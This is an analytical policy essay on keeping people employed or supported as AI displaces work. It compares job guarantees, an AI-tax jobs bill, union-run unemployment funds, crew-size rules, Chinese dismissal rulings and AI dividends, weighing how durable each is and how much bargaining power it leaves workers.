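Rich countries already support many people who don't work. Barnett and colleagues point out that social spending grew from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to 15–35% in developed countries today. Machines made child labour unnecessary, and societies responded by sending children to school. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the rich have less political influence than people think, because otherwise the rich would have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare programmes.

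Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, notes that people in the United States move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and that many others are too young, too old or too ill to work. Taxes, unemployment benefits, child allowances and public health care can support them, and Bruenig thinks the same tools would work if AI put more people out of work. Competition between AI companies should also keep any one of them from taking a huge share of the national income.

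Automation could even make welfare easier to provide. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that governments limit benefits partly to avoid discouraging work. If the economy no longer needed people to work, governments would have less reason to limit benefits, and higher output would give them more to distribute.

These arguments are convincing about what governments could afford but weaker on whether they would keep paying. The editor's introduction to Bruenig's essay concedes that using the available tools "is another matter entirely". The children and pensioners who receive support today have relatives and former colleagues who work, and most workers expect to be old one day. Welfare spending also grew when governments needed a healthy and educated workforce and workers could strike. Those conditions may be why the rich have failed to abolish redistribution, so their failure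 is little evidence that redistribution would survive once those conditions were gone.

Free Systems gives a more specific reason for doubt, which is that people have usually won new social programmes by organising for them. Roosevelt introduced the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, a mass movement for old-age pensions and the threat of something more radical. The financial elite had also lost heavily in the Depression. After an AI-driven boom, the owners of capital would be richer than ever, and the people asking for help might have no work to withhold.

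Welfare states in many countries support severely disabled people who have never worked, although often not with much. This is a problem for the strictest version of the disempowerment argument, which implies that support should depend on economic usefulness. It fits Leicht's view that institutions depend partly on values, and it suggests that democracies could treat people decently for quite a long time after their work stopped mattering. But it doesn't show that recipients could prevent a cut to their support.

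If voters keep their influence, they may use it to ask for jobs rather than cash. Bruenig cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI-caused unemployment by "creating good-paying jobs", while 17% preferred direct income support. If AI had already taken over the needed work, politicians who followed the majority would have to create jobs whose output nobody needed.

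## Proposals to keep people employed as AI spreads

American politicians have begun to propose public jobs for people who lose work to AI, although they expect those jobs to meet real needs. No such programme has yet become law in the United States, but some rules that require employers to keep a person in a post are already in force.

### A federal job guarantee

Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, proposed a federal job guarantee in 2021 and reintroduced it on 17 September 2026. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes "an enforceable legal right to a quality job" for every adult who wants one. The federal government would pay for the jobs and local bodies would run them. Pay would start at $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal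 job guarantee* (2026).

The House of Representatives' *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government to create a Federal job guarantee* (2024) explains how a job guarantee might work. The Labor Department would send money to local employment offices, which would match people with projects. Residents would help choose the projects, such as child care, street repairs and public art. Workers could choose full-time or part-time hours, stay for as long as they needed, and join public-sector unions. The jobs would come with health insurance and a pension, and would not replace unemployment insurance or other benefits.

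The resolution would not create any jobs if the House adopted it, because it only expresses the opinion that the government has a duty to create them. A more modest bill from Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman would set up a trial programme in up to 15 areas of high unemployment, according to *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* (2026), from Booker's office. The bill went to two committees on 12 February 2026 and had gone no further by June, according to Congress Docket's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026). Congress Docket also shows that Pressley's 2024 resolution stopped at the committee stage.

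Supporters have a good answer to the charge of proposing make-work. Watson Coleman, quoted by Cory Booker's office, points to crumbling bridges, toxic water pipes and families who can't find child care. In this view, the work is needed but local governments can't afford it. The 2024 resolution adds that the number of older Americans is expected to nearly double between 2018 and 2060, which will increase the need for care.

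A job guarantee has to employ everyone who applies, but a town needs only so many workers to repair its streets. If 1,000 people apply and the town has useful work for 600, it must turn 400 away or find them something to do. The National Workshops of 1848 had this problem within weeks. Preparing a long list of projects in advance would help, but officials would still have to match jobs to people's skills and to where they live.

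The resolution also says that guaranteed jobs must not displace existing public employees. This would steer new workers towards tasks that nobody is currently paid to do, where a strike would at first disrupt very little. Their bargaining power could grow once people relied on their services. If parents needed a new nursery to get to work, for example, its staff could cause serious disruption by striking. The resolution mentions collective bargaining but not a right to strike, which current law denies to federal employees.

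A wage floor of $25 an hour would affect far more people than those who took the jobs, since nearly 40 million Americans earn less than $17 an hour, according to Booker. Pressley's office expects the guarantee to make low-wage employers raise their pay, much as India's job guarantee did. Some employers would probably automate instead, and more would as AI became cheaper.

The guarantee could protect critics unusually well, because someone dismissed for criticising a supervisor could immediately get another public job at the same wage. But this works only if the supervisor can't influence whoever handles the new application. A local office that handled every application could keep critics waiting.

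The right to sue would help with that problem. The 2024 text leaves the details to later legislation, so it isn't clear whether a court could order an office to hire someone or only to pay compensation. Sponsors also want permanent funding that doesn't need a vote each year. Neither measure could stop a later Congress from repealing the guarantee.

### Jobs paid for by a tax on AI

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Greg Casar's office, describes a bill introduced in August 2026 that would tax large AI companies to fund a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, charities, unions and colleges to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care.

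One bill would fund jobs by taxing companies on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever tax is larger. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates would start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment.

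The starting rates would not support a very large programme. A full-time job at $25 an hour costs about $52,000 a year in wages, so a million of them would cost $52 billion before benefits, materials and supervision. A 3% tax would raise that much only if the companies had about $1.7 trillion in taxable revenue. The sponsors say the rate would rise as more people needed jobs. They also expect the tax to save some jobs, because the tax system currently favours companies that replace people with machines.

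Casar's office did not announce an individual right to a job. Applicants would depend on the agency that awarded the grants and the organisations that received them, so an administration could favour its allies more easily than under a job guarantee. Sending some of the money through unions might limit this favouritism, or it might make the unions reluctant to criticise the agency.

The bill was still a proposal in December. Like Pressley's resolution and Booker's pilot, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won the House in November (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*), so new versions may get further there. President Trump could still veto any bill that reached him.

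### Full employment as the goal

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, makes the most developed case for preferring jobs to cash. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that politicians have been too quick to accept permanently high unemployment and offer people a share of AI's profits instead of jobs. He wants the government to aim for full employment, partly by creating jobs in care and in helping people who need a second chance.

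Part of the argument is about dignity. President Roosevelt's aides told him in the 1930s that cheques would cost much less than work programmes, which had to house, feed and supervise people. Roosevelt chose work to preserve people's self-respect, and because he thought taxpayers would support relief for longer if recipients contributed something. Sperling cites data showing that people who joined one of these programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But the corps planted trees and built parks, so this is weak evidence that jobs with nothing to do would bring the same benefits.

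Sperling also worries that equal payments to everyone would use up the money for creating jobs. A dividend of $1,000 a year for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. At $25 an hour, that would cover the wages of about 6.5 million people, compared with about 7.5 million who are unemployed. A supporter of dividends could reply that many people are too ill to work, and that $1,000 means a lot to a poor family whether or not anyone in it is unemployed.

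Sperling's third argument is that full employment gives workers power, as the Soviet labour shortage did. But workers have this power only if employers compete for them, and unemployment would also stay low if the government hired everyone private firms no longer wanted. A government aiming for full employment should therefore track how many independent employers want workers, as well as the unemployment rate.

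Sperling also wants the government to pay for more of the care people already give, and to count it as work. This care is not make-work, because someone needs it, and families may want a relative to do it even if a machine could. It gives carers little bargaining power, though, since few people would stop looking after a sick parent to put pressure on the government.

Sperling has set out a goal and some priorities but no bill, so nobody could yet enforce the proposal in court. Whether the jobs lasted would depend on how Congress designed and funded them.

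### Unions that run unemployment benefits

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes to strengthen workers' organisations without creating any jobs. People could choose between their state's unemployment insurance and a fund run by a union or similar group. The fund would pay benefits, arrange retraining and help people find work. Employers and workers would finance it through payroll contributions, with a federal subsidy, and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose the fund.

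The plan's main political advantage is that unions would stay in touch with people who had lost their jobs. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, and most workers never deal with a union. Unions in Belgium and the Nordic countries have recruited members this way. In a poll cited by Hertel-Fernandez, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

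Governments can weaken such a system without abolishing it. In 2007 a new Swedish government sharply raised the fees for unemployment funds, and the share of employees in unions fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Under Hertel-Fernandez's plan, the government would also certify the organisations that run funds. Certification is a reasonable protection against fraud, but officials could use it to exclude unions they disliked.

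The larger problem is that insurance works only while most people have jobs. Suppose a fund covers 100 people, collects 2% of each worker's $50,000 salary, and pays $20,000 a year to anyone out of work. With four people unemployed, it collects $96,000 and pays out $80,000. With 50 unemployed, it collects $50,000 and owes $1 million. The federal subsidy would have to cover nearly all the difference, and the union would depend on the government for its money.

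Hertel-Fernandez would prefer Congress to create the system, but it has not. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports on a simpler proposal, Senator Ron Wyden's October bill, which would double the duration of existing benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped. That would give people more time to refuse a bad job, but it wouldn't help them organise.

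### Rules that require a person

Since 2024, the US railway regulator has required at least two crew members on most trains. The railways challenged the rule, but a divided appeals court upheld it, finding that the regulator had reasonably justified it on safety grounds, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*.

Supporters say the second person can help in an emergency and watch for things the driver misses. If so, the post isn't make-work, even though the railway would prefer not to pay for it. The Canadian commission that rejected the firemen's safety argument had studied the work in detail. The American court only had to decide whether the regulator's reasons were good enough, not whether two people are always safer than one.

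Truck drivers' unions have had less success. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A company may still keep someone in the cab voluntarily. Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025, then put an observer in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, although Aurora said the truck didn't need one.

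A rule that requires human workers can give them hold-up power even if their work contributes nothing. Suppose a train can drive itself, but the law requires two people on board. If they walk out, the railway can't legally run the train.

The crew's leverage would have limits. If millions of people were out of work, a railway could easily hire replacements unless the job required a licence that took years to earn. Congress could also remove that leverage by suspending the rule during a strike or banning the strike, as it did on the railways in 1963. In December 2022 it again prevented a national rail strike by imposing a contract that several unions had rejected.

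China's labour tribunals have protected some workers by making it more expensive to replace them. In December 2025 Beijing officials published a case about a man who had collected map data by hand. His employer switched to AI, closed his department and dismissed him, citing a major change in circumstances, a legal ground for ending a contract. The arbitrators ruled against the company because adopting AI had been its own business decision. A court in Hangzhou ruled similarly in the case of a worker who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over his tasks.

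Employers can still automate under these rulings. An employer who dismisses someone unlawfully in China usually has to take the worker back or pay twice the normal severance of one month's wages per year of service. Someone who earned 10,000 yuan a month could receive 160,000 yuan after eight years in the job. If AI did the same job for 20,000 yuan a year, the company would save 100,000 a year and recover the cost in about 19 months. It would also have no duty to hire anyone when a post next fell vacant. The rulings give existing employees bargaining power when the company wants them to leave, but don't help people who are looking for work.

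### Paying people directly

The main alternative is to give everyone a share of the income from AI. Under some plans, a public fund would own part of the AI companies and pay a yearly dividend, while under others people would own the shares themselves. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a stake in those companies. Hertog's proposal for cash payments from Gulf oil income has a similar aim.

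| Plan | Who could end the job or payment? | Could a person enforce it in court? | Who would control the money? | Could participants organise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal job guarantee | Congress, or a local employer in individual cases | Yes, if Congress creates the right | The Treasury and local offices | Yes, in public-sector unions |
| Jobs funded by an AI tax | Congress, the new agency or whoever receives its grants | No individual right announced | The new agency | Probably, depending on the employer |
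| Union-run benefits | Congress, or officials who certify the funds | Probably, as with existing benefits | Unions, with public subsidies | Yes, this is a main purpose |
| Two-person train crews | The regulator or Congress | Mostly up to the regulator | The railway | Yes, they already have unions |
| Chinese limits on dismissal | The employer, at a price | Yes | The employer | Only in official unions |
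| AI dividend | The legislature | Depends on how the law is written | The government, or individuals who own shares | Yes, but without a shared workplace |

Alaska invests some of its oil income and pays nearly every resident an equal dividend each year. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's highest court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Alaskans therefore can't count on a particular amount. But the cut applied to everyone, including the governor's supporters, and the dividend became a major issue in the next election. An official who wanted to punish one critic could do so much more easily by dismissing them from a job than by cutting everyone's dividend.

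Equal payments are harder for a government to use against individuals, but only as long as everyone keeps the right to receive them. Kuwait could have paid its citizens in cash and still cut people off by taking away their nationality. Giving people their own shares might protect them better, since courts generally treat shares as property, but people who need money may sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to investors who ended up with large stakes.

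### What would still work if nobody needed human labour

Most of these plans would help workers more during the transition than after it. A guaranteed job helps people refuse bad offers from private employers, which is useful only while those employers are hiring. A union can help people find new work only if there is some. The Chinese rulings will matter less as current employees retire.

A law that requires a human worker for certain jobs could preserve bargaining power for longer, because employers would need people regardless of what machines can do. But it would cover only the jobs legislators chose to protect, and businesses would have more reason to lobby against it as people became more expensive relative to machines. A dividend would not give people a way to stop production, but it would let them strike, protest or leave a make-work job without losing that part of their income.

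Payroll contributions that fund these programs would shrink as people lose their jobs, while a tax on AI companies or a stake in them should bring in more as AI does more of the work. But a government that relied on income from AI companies would start to resemble a rentier state.

The American plans to create jobs generally assume that human work will remain useful. Casar's bill would pay people to build homes, Pressley's resolution lists child care and street repairs, and Hertel-Fernandez expects retrained workers to find new employers. The assumption is reasonable for now, given how much of this work is undone. Sperling recognises that it could fail, and in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* treats the possible marginalisation of human workers as one of the most important and uncertain questions about AI.

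If machines could build the homes and look after the children more cheaply, and people were happy to let them, the same programmes would become make-work without any change in the law. Supporters could still defend the programmes as a source of self-respect and social contact, but they would need to explain why a future government should keep funding them and what the workers could do if it stopped.
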